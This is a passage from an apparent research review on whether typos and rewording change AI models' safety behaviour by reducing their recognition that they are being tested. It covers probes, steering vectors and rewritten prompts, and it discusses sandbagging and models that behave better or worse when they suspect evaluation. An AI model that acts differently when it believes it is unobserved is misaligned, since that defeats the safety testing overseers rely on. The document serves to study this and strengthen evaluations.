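Neither study used typos, but their results suggest how typos could change safety behaviour selectively. The meaning of a request often depends on several words, while refusal may depend heavily on one, so noise could disrupt refusal more often than comprehension.

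A hypothetical model refuses a harmful request only if it recognises one particular word. That word is a clue to the request's meaning, and the rest of the sentence contains a second. If noise makes each clue unrecognisable with a probability of 10%, independently of the other, the model loses both clues in 1% of requests and misunderstands them. In another 9%, it loses only the word that triggers refusal, so it understands the request and complies. Harmful compliance therefore rises from 0% to 9%, while the rate of useful answers to harmless requests that also contain two clues falls by only 1 point. The difference in differences is +10 points, and comprehension failures are rare. These are the results we would expect if noise reduced test recognition, but this model has no concept of a test.

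Real models do not depend so completely on one word, and the noise in Maddula's experiment seldom raised harmful compliance. The only statistically significant rise was in Mistral, from 91.0% to 98.7%, with emojis and the question frame. The same form lowered harmful compliance in both Gemma models. Sensitivity to wording can therefore move behaviour in either direction, so a selective rise is weaker evidence for this explanation than it would be if the explanation predicted only rises. But changes in wording have large effects in many models, so researchers must still include sensitivity to wording in the comparison.

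A researcher could compare prompts where noise happens to alter words that influence a model's refusals with prompts where it alters other words. If the model refuses less because typos make the prompt look less like a test, their location should matter little, because both kinds of prompt look equally careless. If refusal depends on wording, most of the change should occur when the noise alters the influential words. The researcher would also need to measure the model's comprehension in both groups, since those words may carry more of the meaning.

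The choice of harmless control requests also matters, because noise can barely lower a refusal rate that is already near zero. Three models that Klerings and colleagues tested refused at most 1% of ordinary everyday requests, but between 10% and 35% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. If refusal depends on wording, noise should reduce these needless refusals along with refusals of harmful requests. Lost test recognition could also reduce both if recognising a test had made the model overcautious, so a fall in both would fit either explanation. If refusals of harmful requests fell while needless refusals stayed the same, dependence on wording would be a less likely explanation.

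## Test questions rewritten as users' messages

The argument also assumes that noise lowers test recognition, but neither the Haiku experiment nor the studies of noisy harmful requests measured this. Several researchers have measured recognition before and after rewriting test prompts to look like users' messages, although their rewrites changed much more than spelling.

### Competition problems as homework pleas

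*Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* used 290 problems from three sets published in 2025: 30 from AIME, 60 from HMMT and 200 from Olympmath. All three came out after the knowledge cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the project's main model. This matters because a model that has memorised a problem from its training data can identify it as a test question however it is phrased.

Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the problems as a student's pleas for help, and Sonnet judged whether each version came from a test. Sonnet's answers depended heavily on the question's wording, so the project averaged them over five wordings. Sonnet also judged real conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared. It identified the rewritten problems as test material almost as rarely as it did the real conversations.

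The project compared accuracy only on the 30 AIME problems, and reports that rewriting them did not change what had to be solved. However, the runs on rewritten problems mistakenly kept the standard AIME instructions and formatting, so Sonnet saw a student's plea alongside instructions typical of a benchmark. The comparison is some evidence that Sonnet could still understand the problems, but it cannot show how well Sonnet does when it no longer recognises a test. The sample is also small. If Sonnet solved 24 of 30 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 63% to 90%.

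Even a flawless accuracy comparison would not have tested for sandbagging, because Sonnet has no evident reason to hide its ability at competition maths. The project lists testing known cases of sandbagging and deception as a next step.

The project never varied the typos alone, but they may have contributed little. Homework is one of the few situations in which real people send exam questions to a chatbot, so the backstory, unlike a misspelt word, gives an innocent explanation for a prompt that would otherwise look like a test.

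Atharva, who ran the project, pointed out in reply to a reader that Sonnet was judging where a text came from, not whether someone was testing the model at that moment, and that being asked about the source might make it suspicious. That suspicion should affect both versions, so it partly cancels in the comparison. But if Sonnet doesn't assess the source of a maths problem while solving it, there is no test recognition for typos to remove.

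#### When the content gives the test away

Disguise seems to work less well on safety tests. In *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic*, Ivanov and dan_moken (2025) added typos and informal wording, softened the conflict between the model's goals, and lengthened the prompts from 2,000–3,000 tokens to as many as 12,000. The gain in realism for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was modest, and they concluded that an effective disguise would have to remove deeper cues.

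*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found a similar limit with Petri, Anthropic's program for automated audits, in which one model plays the user and tests another over many turns. The researchers built a generator whose messages were hard to tell from those of real users, and gave it to the model playing the user. Individual messages became more realistic, but whole audits did not, because the structure of the story and the harmful scenario still revealed that they were tests.

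Typos can make a hard maths question look like a real message from a careless student, but they do little to make it believable that an office assistant would find evidence of fraud in one email and a way to hide it in the next. Typos may therefore reduce test recognition least in tests like the fraud scenario, where reducing it would matter most.

### Role-play scenarios as requests for advice

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) measured both behaviour and a sign of test recognition. They used 371 role-play scenarios. A typical scenario gives the model a character with a reason to lie, then has someone ask that character a question. In one, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline, and the manager asks why.

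The procedure had four steps:

1. A probe scored each prompt from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. A higher score meant that the prompt looked more like real use.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven conversational versions of the prompt.
3. The version with the highest probe score replaced the original, unless none scored higher than the original did.
4. Six models answered both the original and the chosen version, and other language models labelled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

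Rewriting raised the mean probe score from 0.056 to 0.073. The share of prompts above the threshold for real use rose from 14.8% (55) to 26.4% (98), so the probe still classed almost three quarters as tests. The table shows how the answers changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
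| Claude 4.1 Opus | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |
| Average | +12.6 | −25.5 | +12.8 |

#### The unexpected direction

On average, the models became more honest and refused more often when the prompts looked less like tests. One would expect the opposite from models that behave better when they think they are being tested. By contrast, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing that model's internal signs of test recognition sometimes increased misaligned behaviour.

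One possible reason is that actions in a simulation have no consequences, which is how Li and colleagues explained bad behaviour in tests. Some results in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* fit this idea. Across 35 open models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real. But it also fell, to 13.2%, when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the answer. Both claims made the models more cautious, so greater caution does not show which claim a model believed.

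A simpler explanation is that rewriting changed the task. In the original deadline scenario, Claude spoke as the employee and made up an excuse about software problems. In the rewritten version, a user who had missed a deadline asked what to tell their manager, and Claude's answer counted as honest. A model may lie in character but not advise a user to lie, whether or not it recognises a test.

The grading may have exaggerated the change. The grading model was told to count an answer as a refusal if it discussed honesty or deception instead of attempting a reply. Good advice to the employee, unlike an actor's line, might well discuss honesty, and so could have been counted as a refusal.

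The size of the effect also points to a cause other than recognition. Llama, the model whose activations the probe read, gave 145 fewer deceptive answers, but only 43 prompts crossed the probe's threshold. Even if Llama had stopped lying on all 43, the remaining drop of 102 would need another explanation. This calculation is rough because it assumes that recognition is all or nothing and that the threshold is accurate, but the gap is large.

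#### A probe score that could only rise

The higher probe scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the procedure kept whichever version scored highest. Suppose the seven versions look no more like real use than the original does, but their scores scatter around the original's with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the seven would average about 0.0135 above the original, which is most of the reported gain of 0.017. The procedure also kept the original whenever no version scored higher, so no prompt's score could fall.

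Conversational rewriting probably raised the scores somewhat. The researchers could have measured how much by picking each version with one probe and scoring it with a second probe trained on different prompts.

Xiong and colleagues also found that answers to prompts with larger gains in probe score more often changed from deceptive to honest or to refusals. Heavier rewriting could cause both, since it changes a prompt's style and its task together. The researchers divide a weighted count of changed answers by 0.3, the relative rise in Llama's mean probe score, and call the result awareness elasticity. Because the divisor is the same for all six models, the measure ranks them by how much their answers changed and doesn't show that recognition caused the changes.

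In a control condition closer to input noise, Xiong and colleagues perturbed sentences at random instead of rewriting them for realism, and the number of prompts above the threshold went from 55 to 56. Random perturbation may not resemble typing errors, and the control did not include selecting the best of several versions. Still, perturbing the text was not enough to make the probe classify it as real use.

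### Probes that respond to layout

A probe trained to distinguish test questions from users' messages may learn to detect layout instead, because test questions often have lettered options or a fixed template and users' messages seldom do. The ICLR workshop paper *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the effects of a prompt's purpose and layout by varying them independently. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classed as tests.

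| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Structured | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Free-form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' messages | Real use | Free-form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages recast as benchmark questions | Real use | Structured | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and users' messages of matched length. It classified prompts by their layout, so it was almost always wrong on the other two sets.

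Tone had little effect on this probe. When a model rewrote users' messages in formal, academic prose without a template, the probe classed almost none of them as tests. When messages were recast as benchmark questions, it flagged about 94% of those with conversational wording and about 90% of those with formal wording. Adding slang and typos to a multiple-choice question would therefore probably leave the probe's reading high. Removing the answer options would lower the reading sharply, even if the model still took the question for a test.

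The paired probe learned from all four sets, so layout no longer predicted the label. Devbunova takes the probe's success on held-out prompts as a sign that the model represents purpose separately from layout. But each set came from a different source or rewriting process, and the held-out prompts came from the same four sets, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. It classed every opening line of dialogue as a test, although these lines contain little to suggest one. Prompts from new sources would be a better check.

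Neither probe classed any of 920 harmful prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test. Because the count was already zero, adding typos could not lower it, so these probes could not show that noise reduced test recognition on harmful requests.

Asking the model directly has the same problem as probing it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* gave open models Devbunova's four kinds of prompt and asked them which prompts were tests. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, no better than guessing, because it called nearly every structured prompt a test.

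### Cues that typos leave in place

Larger models seem to depend less on layout. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models, ranging from 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters, to decide whether prompts came from tests and explain their reasoning. Another model sorted the explanations by the cue they relied on.

In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations cited layout or artificial details. One test prompt with such a detail has a traveller arriving in a city called Exampleville. In the two largest models, 60 to 66% of explanations cited layout or artificial details, and about another third named a known benchmark or reasoned about what the prompt was for.

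A model's explanation may not match what drove its answer, so the researchers also estimated how much each token pushed two of the models towards answering "evaluation". The most influential 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the total effect in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. Noise that damages a few tokens could therefore lower recognition in a small model, while a large model would still have many other cues.

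Singh and Chaudhary then had a language model rewrite 200 prompts with strong signs of test recognition, removing test-like phrases and replacing artificial names with realistic ones while keeping the data unchanged. On average, 48.2% of the labels changed from test to real use, from 39.0% for Llama-3 8B to 59.5% for Phi-3 Mini. The researchers did not measure whether the models also performed their tasks differently.

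Some of these labels might have changed with any rewording, particularly because the researchers had selected prompts with extreme readings. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that neutral paraphrases, with no attempt at disguise, made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate at telling whether developers were overseeing them, and shifted different models in opposite directions. Researchers should therefore compare any fall in test recognition after adding typos or rewriting a prompt with the change after a neutral paraphrase.

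Typos alone would probably have less effect than this editing, because a few errors can leave most of a test's visible structure unchanged. A question that misspells "Exampleville" still has an invented city in it, and MulTypo's errors spare the first letter of each word, so they don't alter one-letter option labels.

### Measures that disagree

Researchers mostly measure test recognition by asking the model, by looking for mentions of testing in its replies, or by probing its activations. When asked directly, many models call most prompts tests, including messages from real users. Anthropic considers these answers hard to interpret because nobody knows how well calibrated they are. Looking for mentions of testing misses most cases in which a model recognises a test.

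Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's scores with what six models said about being tested. Each model replied three times to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and another model scored every reply for signs of test recognition, from 0 (none) to 3. The two sets of scores barely correlated. The strongest correlation at any layer of any model was below 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In four of the six models, a random direction in the activations correlated with the reply scores at least as strongly as the probe did.

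Part of the reason is that the models hardly ever mentioned being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0, and so many ties limit how high the correlation can go. If a share p of replies scores above 0, all with the same score, and the probe ranks every one of them above the rest, the rank correlation is:

maximum correlation = √(3 × p × (1 − p))

For Olmo3-32B, which scored above 0 on 6.1% of replies, the maximum possible correlation is about 0.41. Nemotron3-49B scored above 0 on 0.17% of replies, which lowers the maximum to about 0.07, so even a perfect probe would have looked poor on it. Qwen3-32B had the highest observed correlation, 0.188, compared with 0.134 for a random direction and a maximum of about 0.39. The low correlations are weak evidence that the probe was wrong, but they show that neither measure can replace the other.

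The two measures may also detect different things. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* distinguishes recognition that a model states, recognition that shapes its written reasoning without being stated, and recognition that affects its answer without appearing in the reasoning. A count of mentions captures only the first. When Anthropic revised Petri to make such mentions rarer, it expected unstated recognition to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. If typos reduce mentions, the model may still recognise the test but have stopped commenting on it.

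Other measures also disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared several measures of recognition and its effects across open models, and only 1 of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. It was a strong correlation between how well a model detected tests and how it responded to changes in the framing of harmful requests.

Typos can also shift a probe's reading even when the model still understands the prompt. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found this with probes for malicious prompts.

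### Checking that recognition fell

A researcher could measure the effect of typos by extending the homework experiment to four versions of each problem: the original, the original with typos, the student's message in correct spelling, and the student's message with typos. Suppose a model identifies these as test material 90%, 85%, 20% and 15% of the time. Typos then lower recognition by 5 points in either style, and rewriting the problem as a student's message lowers it by 70. If the figures were instead 90%, 90%, 40% and 15%, typos would lower recognition only in the student's message, and an experiment that added them only to bare test questions would show no effect.

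The project's 290 problems would be enough for a useful comparison. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the usual standard, requires about 200 prompts per version, or fewer if every version uses the same problems and the model's answers to each problem are correlated across versions.

The measure needs its own controls because typos might make a model answer "no" more often to any question about a text. A researcher could also ask whether the text came from a real user. A general tendency to say "no" would reduce "yes" answers to both this question and the question of whether the text is a test, whereas lost test recognition should reduce "yes" answers about a test and increase those about a real user. An unrelated question, such as whether the text is about geometry, would show whether the model still understands the prompt well enough to judge it.

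Before using a probe, the researcher should also confirm that it separates tests from real messages with the same layout, including messages from sources not in its training data. Adding typos to the real messages as well as the tests would show whether the probe still works on noisy text.

A neutral paraphrase and the full student's message would make good reference points. If typos lower the reading no more than the paraphrase does, there is no evidence that they disguise the test. If the student's message also leaves the reading unchanged, the measure may be too insensitive for us to interpret the result with typos.

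A study also has to measure recognition and behaviour in the same model and with the same prompts, including any system prompt. The homework project measured accuracy with benchmark instructions left in place, and Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate used Llama's activations to judge prompts for five other models. Asking the model about recognition in a separate conversation would keep the question from affecting how it does the task.

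Every measure of test recognition has known faults, so a fall in two measures with different weaknesses would be more convincing than a large fall in one. A direct question and a probe that passes the layout check would be a reasonable pair. One could also train a model to show a harmless habit, such as adding notes on data types to its code, only when it recognises a test, and then count how often the habit appears with and without typos. This would measure recognition while the model works, without asking about it, but the trained model may not recognise tests in the same way as the original.

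## Lowering test recognition directly

Losing test recognition can change a model's behaviour only as far as that behaviour depended on it. To estimate this dependence without altering the spelling of the question, researchers can steer the model's activations, tell it whether it is in a test, or edit what it writes about testing in its reasoning. The results indicate how far, and in which direction, noise could shift behaviour by reducing test recognition.

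### Steering and its control

A steering vector needs a direction and a length. Heidari and colleagues reused v, the direction behind their probe, which they had built from paired prompts with a recipe from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Tim Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Subtracting within each pair cancels most of what the two prompts have in common. The researchers then multiplied v by m, the typical length of the model's activations at that layer. Steering changes each activation a to:

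a + α × m × v

The steering strength α is positive when steering towards real use and negative when steering towards a test. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

Adding a vector of that size can disrupt a model whatever the vector's direction, so the usual control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layers. If the random vector changes behaviour as much as the steering vector does, general disruption is enough to explain the result.

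*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* applied this control to Llama-3.1-8B. Steering a single layer had barely affected three other models, so the researchers steered three layers of Llama at once. Its AUROC for telling tests from real use fell from 0.676 to 0.552, close to chance, while the random vector changed it by only 0.009. Across 200 harmful requests, the success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points when Llama was steered towards real use and rose by 7.5 points when it was steered towards a test. The random vector did not reproduce these shifts. They are the opposite of what one would expect if Llama behaved more safely when it recognised a test.

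#### What a random vector leaves open

Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, with a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A random vector therefore shifts a property such as formality or refusal only about 1.6% as far as an equally long vector aimed at that property. Comparing the steering vector with a random one controls for the size of the change to the activations, but not for other meaningful properties that the steering vector might affect.

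For example, *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes steering a model towards or away from the idea that a program will grade its answers. The original vector mixed two differences: whether a program or a person does the grading, and whether the grade depends on correctness or quality. The author also tested each difference with the other removed. The table shows percentages at steering strengths of −0.1 and +0.1. The first two columns are rates of harmful behaviour in role-play scenarios, and TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions.

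| Vector | Murder | Leaking | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 → 88 | 72 → 88 | 87.0 → 82.3 |
| Program or person only | 72 → 72 | 72 → 72 | 87.0 → 83.8 |
| Correctness or quality only | 56 → 78 | 50 → 92 | 84.8 → 84.2 |
| Random | 66 → 72 | 78 → 62 | 84.1 → 85.1 |

The grader's identity made no difference to either harmful behaviour. The effect seems to have come from the grading criterion, and a random control could not have shown this.

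The random vector also changed leaking by 16 points, as much as the original vector did, but in the opposite direction. All the rates for harmful behaviour are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs each. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 9 points, so chance could produce a 16-point change but is unlikely to explain the original vector's 34-point change in murder. With so few runs, one random vector is a weak control. Testing several would show how much the results vary without any relevant steering.

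Steering against test recognition may have the same problem of changing several properties at once. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites evidence that directions used to suppress recognition overlap with directions representing the user's intent. A model steered away from recognising a test might therefore refuse less because the user seems more innocent. The paper also cites a finding by Read and colleagues that unrelated vectors can match those designed to suppress recognition. A convincing experiment would include both unrelated and random vectors as controls.

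### A harmless habit that depends on recognition

Researchers can more easily check whether steering works when they know how a model should behave once it stops recognising a test. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write more type hints (notes on data types) in its Python code when it recognised a test.

The researchers also taught the model to treat references to a fictional organisation, Wood Labs, as evidence of a test. They trained it further to keep users from persuading it otherwise. Even with the Wood Labs cue present, steering made the model write code as it would for a real user.

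A later check on 128 coding tasks found that a short message could have almost the same effect. The model added hints in 82% of the possible places with the cue and 26% without it. With the cue present, adding "INFO: Not evaluation" to the user's message lowered the rate to 29%. Conversational claims such as "You're deployed now" did not work, probably because the extra training had covered ordinary denials better than messages that looked like system notices. Hua repeated the check and found the same effect, with slightly different figures.

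*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a similar result for another model trained to show a harmless marker when it recognises a test. Stating in the system prompt that the situation was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset and worked better than steering. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The two statements differ in meaning, since a developer can test a model that is already in use.

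These messages show that a small change to a prompt can produce a large change in behaviour if the behaviour depends on test recognition. The 56-point gap in type hints can't be used to predict the effect in ordinary models, because training created the gap. The messages also don't show that typos would have a similar effect, because they explicitly state that there is no test.

### Anthropic's steering experiments

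Anthropic has steered models that nobody deliberately trained to act differently in tests. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified internal features that had strengthened during alignment training, then suppressed some of them. Several represented fake or suspicious content, fiction, or machine-generated text. According to Hobbhahn's description of a chart in the model's system card (the safety report published with it), suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model much less likely to say it was being tested and increased misaligned behaviour.

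Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that suppressing a vector that contrasts testing with conversation lowered stated test recognition from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If those figures are right and the two change in proportion, typos that lowered stated recognition by 10 points might raise misaligned behaviour by roughly 0.1 to 2 points.

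Random controls matter especially here because misaligned behaviour started at zero. Any disturbance that affected it could only increase it, so an increase alone could not distinguish lower test recognition from damage.

A later Anthropic system card did report such controls, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. With the most effective steering vector, the newer model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. The direction of steering therefore mattered, but the comparison with random vectors cannot show that steering changed only test recognition.

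Stated recognition may also understate how much recognition there was to remove. The same thread quotes an Anthropic estimate for a scenario in which the model could commit blackmail. Using a tool that interprets activations, Anthropic found that the unsteered model very often recognised the test without saying so.

### Conflicting results from written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so researchers can add or remove statements about being tested and see how the answer changes. Two studies from 2026 did this with open models and reached different conclusions.

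In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom concluded that a model's statements about being tested make it look safer in tests. The paper appeared in May on the website of Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Its benchmarks included FORTRESS and four other sets of harmful or adversarial prompts, according to Zhuang and Aranguri's follow-up, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*. For Kimi K2.5, Aranguri and Bloom compared continuations that started just before such a statement with continuations that started just after it. Zhuang and Aranguri report that in this model the statement itself caused the shift in compliance.

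Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into models' reasoning, or removed them. According to Jonnalagadda's (2026) summary, this had a limited effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that a model can write a similar statement again after the original is removed. When Zhuang and Aranguri ran the before-and-after comparison on Qwen3-32B, the model soon did this in 66% of the continuations that started before the statement. If such a statement raises refusals by 20 points but returns in 66% of the continuations meant to lack it, the comparison will show a difference of only about 7 points (0.34 × 20). The models that Knecht and colleagues tested could also have rewritten the removed statements.

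Recognition can also affect behaviour without appearing in the reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to write more type hints in test-like situations. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until their detector found no mentions of testing. Even then, a Nemotron model's use of type hints was 7.0 percentage points higher on test-like prompts than on matched real-use prompts. For a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the difference was 65.3 points.

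The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Knecht and colleagues' result suggests that statements about testing often have little influence, but recognition could still have a large one. A statement might also affect behaviour more than recognition alone, since writing that someone may be checking whether the model refuses draws its attention to refusing. Aranguri and Bloom's result could then overstate how much a model's behaviour would change if noise made it less suspicious.

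The effect may also depend on the task. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K2.5 behaved much the same in a blackmail scenario whether or not it mentioned being tested. A large effect on refusals of harmful requests may not carry over to other safety tests, even in the same model.

#### What the model thinks the test is for

Zhuang and Aranguri's main experiment gives a rough upper limit for the effect of stated test recognition in one model, Qwen3-32B. They chose the 55 FORTRESS prompts that produced the most stated recognition and collected 500 replies to each. Another model classified each reply based on any statements about a test in its reasoning.

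| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of replies (%) | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1 | 34.7 |
| A test of ability | 10.4 | 42.6 |
| A test of safety | 10.9 | 79.8 |
| Both | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| A test, with no purpose given | 4.0 | 77.2 |

The refusal rate averaged about 62% across all replies that mentioned a test, compared with 34.7% for the rest. Replies that mentioned a test made up only a third of the total, so lowering their refusal rate to 34.7% would have reduced the overall rate by about 9 points. These prompts were the most likely to raise suspicion, so the reduction should be smaller for a typical set.

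Some of the 9 points probably come from differences between prompts, because a blatantly harmful request might make the model both suspect a test and refuse. The gap between replies that mention a safety test and those that mention no test falls from 45 to 35 points when every prompt gets equal weight. Unstated recognition could make the true effect larger, since the model may have recognised a test in some replies without mentioning it.

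Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted statements into 52 pieces of reasoning that had not mentioned a test. They compared 11 statements about ability or safety with "The user is testing me" and found that each changed compliance by between about 1 and 13 points. Compliance differed by 21.9 points between their main pair of statements, one about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. In the discussion, statements about ability are linked with less refusal, but in the detailed results most of them reduced compliance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the supposed purpose of a test affects compliance than it is of which purpose increases it. It also cannot show the effect of recognition itself, because the comparison statement mentions a test too.

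Noise could change which kind of test the model recognises without making it less likely to recognise one. A neatly formatted harmful request might look like a safety test, while the same request with odd spelling might look like a test of reading ability. The model's answer to "Is this a test?" would stay the same, but its behaviour would change. Zhuang and Aranguri produced a similar shift, from safety to ability, by steering Qwen3-32B towards test recognition. The share of its statements that mentioned only safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, and the share that mentioned only ability rose from 28.9% to 57.0%.

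### Models that change in opposite directions

Researchers can tell a model it is being tested without changing the request. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, Jonnalagadda used a system prompt to tell models that safety researchers were about to review the response. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, and Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison.

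The notice may have done more than inform the models that they were being tested. Claude may have treated the researchers' involvement as a legitimate reason for the request, while Qwen may have treated it as a sign that they were looking for unsafe answers. The results come from an unreviewed draft, but they show how misleading an average across models could be, since the mean change for these two, −6 points, doesn't describe either one.

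Jonnagaladda also compared prompts that Apollo Research had labelled as tests with prompts it had labelled as real use. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, six models refused the test prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13.0 points, a statistically significant difference in five of them. But the two sets contain different prompts, and the test prompts may have been more worrying, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the effect of recognition.

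*Value Leakage* (2026) measured a different behaviour, the tendency of models' own values to bias their answers. The study added a note to the start of each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. In almost all the models shown, the note increased stated recognition and reduced bias. A disguise that lowered recognition might therefore increase bias in these models, while it might reduce harmful help in Llama-3.1-8B.

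Steering can also shift behaviour in different directions. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing test recognition altered compliance with harmful requests more in some models than in others, and not always in the same direction.

### How large a shift recognition could explain

A simple model connects these results to noise. Let t be the rate of some behaviour when the model recognises a test, and u the rate when it does not. If noise lowers the share of prompts that the model recognises as tests by d, then:

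expected change through recognition = d × (u − t)

Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance was about 15 points lower when the model was steered towards real use than when it was steered towards a test. If those extremes correspond to recognising no prompts as tests and recognising all of them, then u − t is about −15 points, and typos that lowered recognition by 10 percentage points would reduce harmful compliance by about 1.5 points. Detecting a change that small from a baseline of 20%, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 11,000 replies in each condition, or fewer if both conditions used the same requests.

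The same estimate limits how much of a change in behaviour recognition can explain. If noise changed this model's harmful compliance by 30 points, even a complete loss of recognition would account for only half of the change. Mistral's harmful compliance fell by 32 points when Maddula replaced letters with look-alikes. If recognition affected Mistral no more than Llama, most of that fall must have another cause. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody steered Mistral in that experiment.

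A limit of this kind depends on how far steering changed recognition. A weak vector might leave most recognition in place, making the effect of recognition on behaviour look too small, while a strong one might push activations further than any real prompt would. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring recognition in the same way under steering and under noise. Suppose steering lowers the share of prompts that a model calls tests from 80% to 20%, and harmful compliance rises by 12 points, or 0.2 points for each point of recognition lost. If typos lower recognition from 80% to 70%, they should then raise compliance by about 2 points. If compliance rose by 12 points instead, reduced recognition would leave about 10 of them unexplained.

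Counting statements about testing is a poor way to make this comparison. Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards real use did not consistently reduce such statements, because most of the models rarely made any even without steering. So a steering vector could fail to lower the count whether or not it lowered recognition. If behaviour didn't change either, it would be unclear whether recognition had no effect on behaviour or the steering had failed to reduce it.

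Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose losing recognition raises compliance by 20 points on half of a set of prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other half. Steering the model on every prompt would leave average compliance unchanged. But if noise removed recognition only on the first half, average compliance would rise by 10 points. Researchers should therefore estimate the steering effect separately for different groups of prompts, such as blunt and disguised requests, before ruling out recognition as the cause of a large shift.

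The estimate also has to come from the model and task in question. Small effects in ordinary models are weak evidence about a suspected sandbagger, whose score might depend heavily on whether it recognises a test. If an intervention clearly lowers test recognition in the suspected model but barely changes its dangerous-capability score in any group of questions, a large rise in that score under typos probably has another cause.

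## What the cases share, and a test that combines them

Each row of the table covers one kind of change that researchers made to a model or its prompts. The last column gives the explanation that best fits the evidence.

| What researchers changed | Measured test recognition? | Measured comprehension? | Control tasks | Direction | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling of ordinary benchmark questions | No | Only through scores | Several tasks to compare | Scores fell, unevenly | Comprehension loss |
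| Spelling, case and tone of patients' messages | No | Only through accuracy | None | Towards less care | Inference about the writer, or general brittleness |
| Weights of sandbagging models | No | No | Honest versions of the same models | Scores rose | Disrupted sandbagging |
| Spelling of coding tasks for Haiku | No | No | Two other benchmarks | Score rose on coding only | A grader that read only the last block of code |
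| Characters in harmful requests | No | Yes, from the replies | None | Harmful compliance mostly fell | Misunderstanding, or an added question frame |
| Language of harmful requests | No | Yes, in separate queries | Harmless requests | Harmful answers fell in small models; tool use rose in some large ones | Comprehension loss, sometimes of the harm alone |
| Sentence form of harmful requests | No | Partly, with a probe for harm | Harmless requests, for a few models | Harmful compliance rose | Refusal tied to familiar wording |
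| Style of competition maths problems | Yes, by asking | Accuracy on 30 problems | None | Recognition fell, accuracy held | A believable homework story |
| Style of role-play scenarios | Yes, with a probe | No | None | Deception fell, refusals rose | A changed task |
| Activations, or notices about testing | In most studies | Rarely | Random vectors, in some studies | Differed between models | Changed recognition, mixed with side effects |

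Researchers who altered only spelling or characters did not measure how this affected test recognition. Those who measured recognition rewrote whole prompts, steered the model or told it about the test. So no case in the table shows that noise changed behaviour by lowering recognition.

The size of the effects is also uncertain. *StealthEval*, another version of the role-play study, reports the same 30% gain in mean probe score, but deceptive answers fell by only 12.4% on average, compared with 25.5 points in the other version.

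### The closest existing studies

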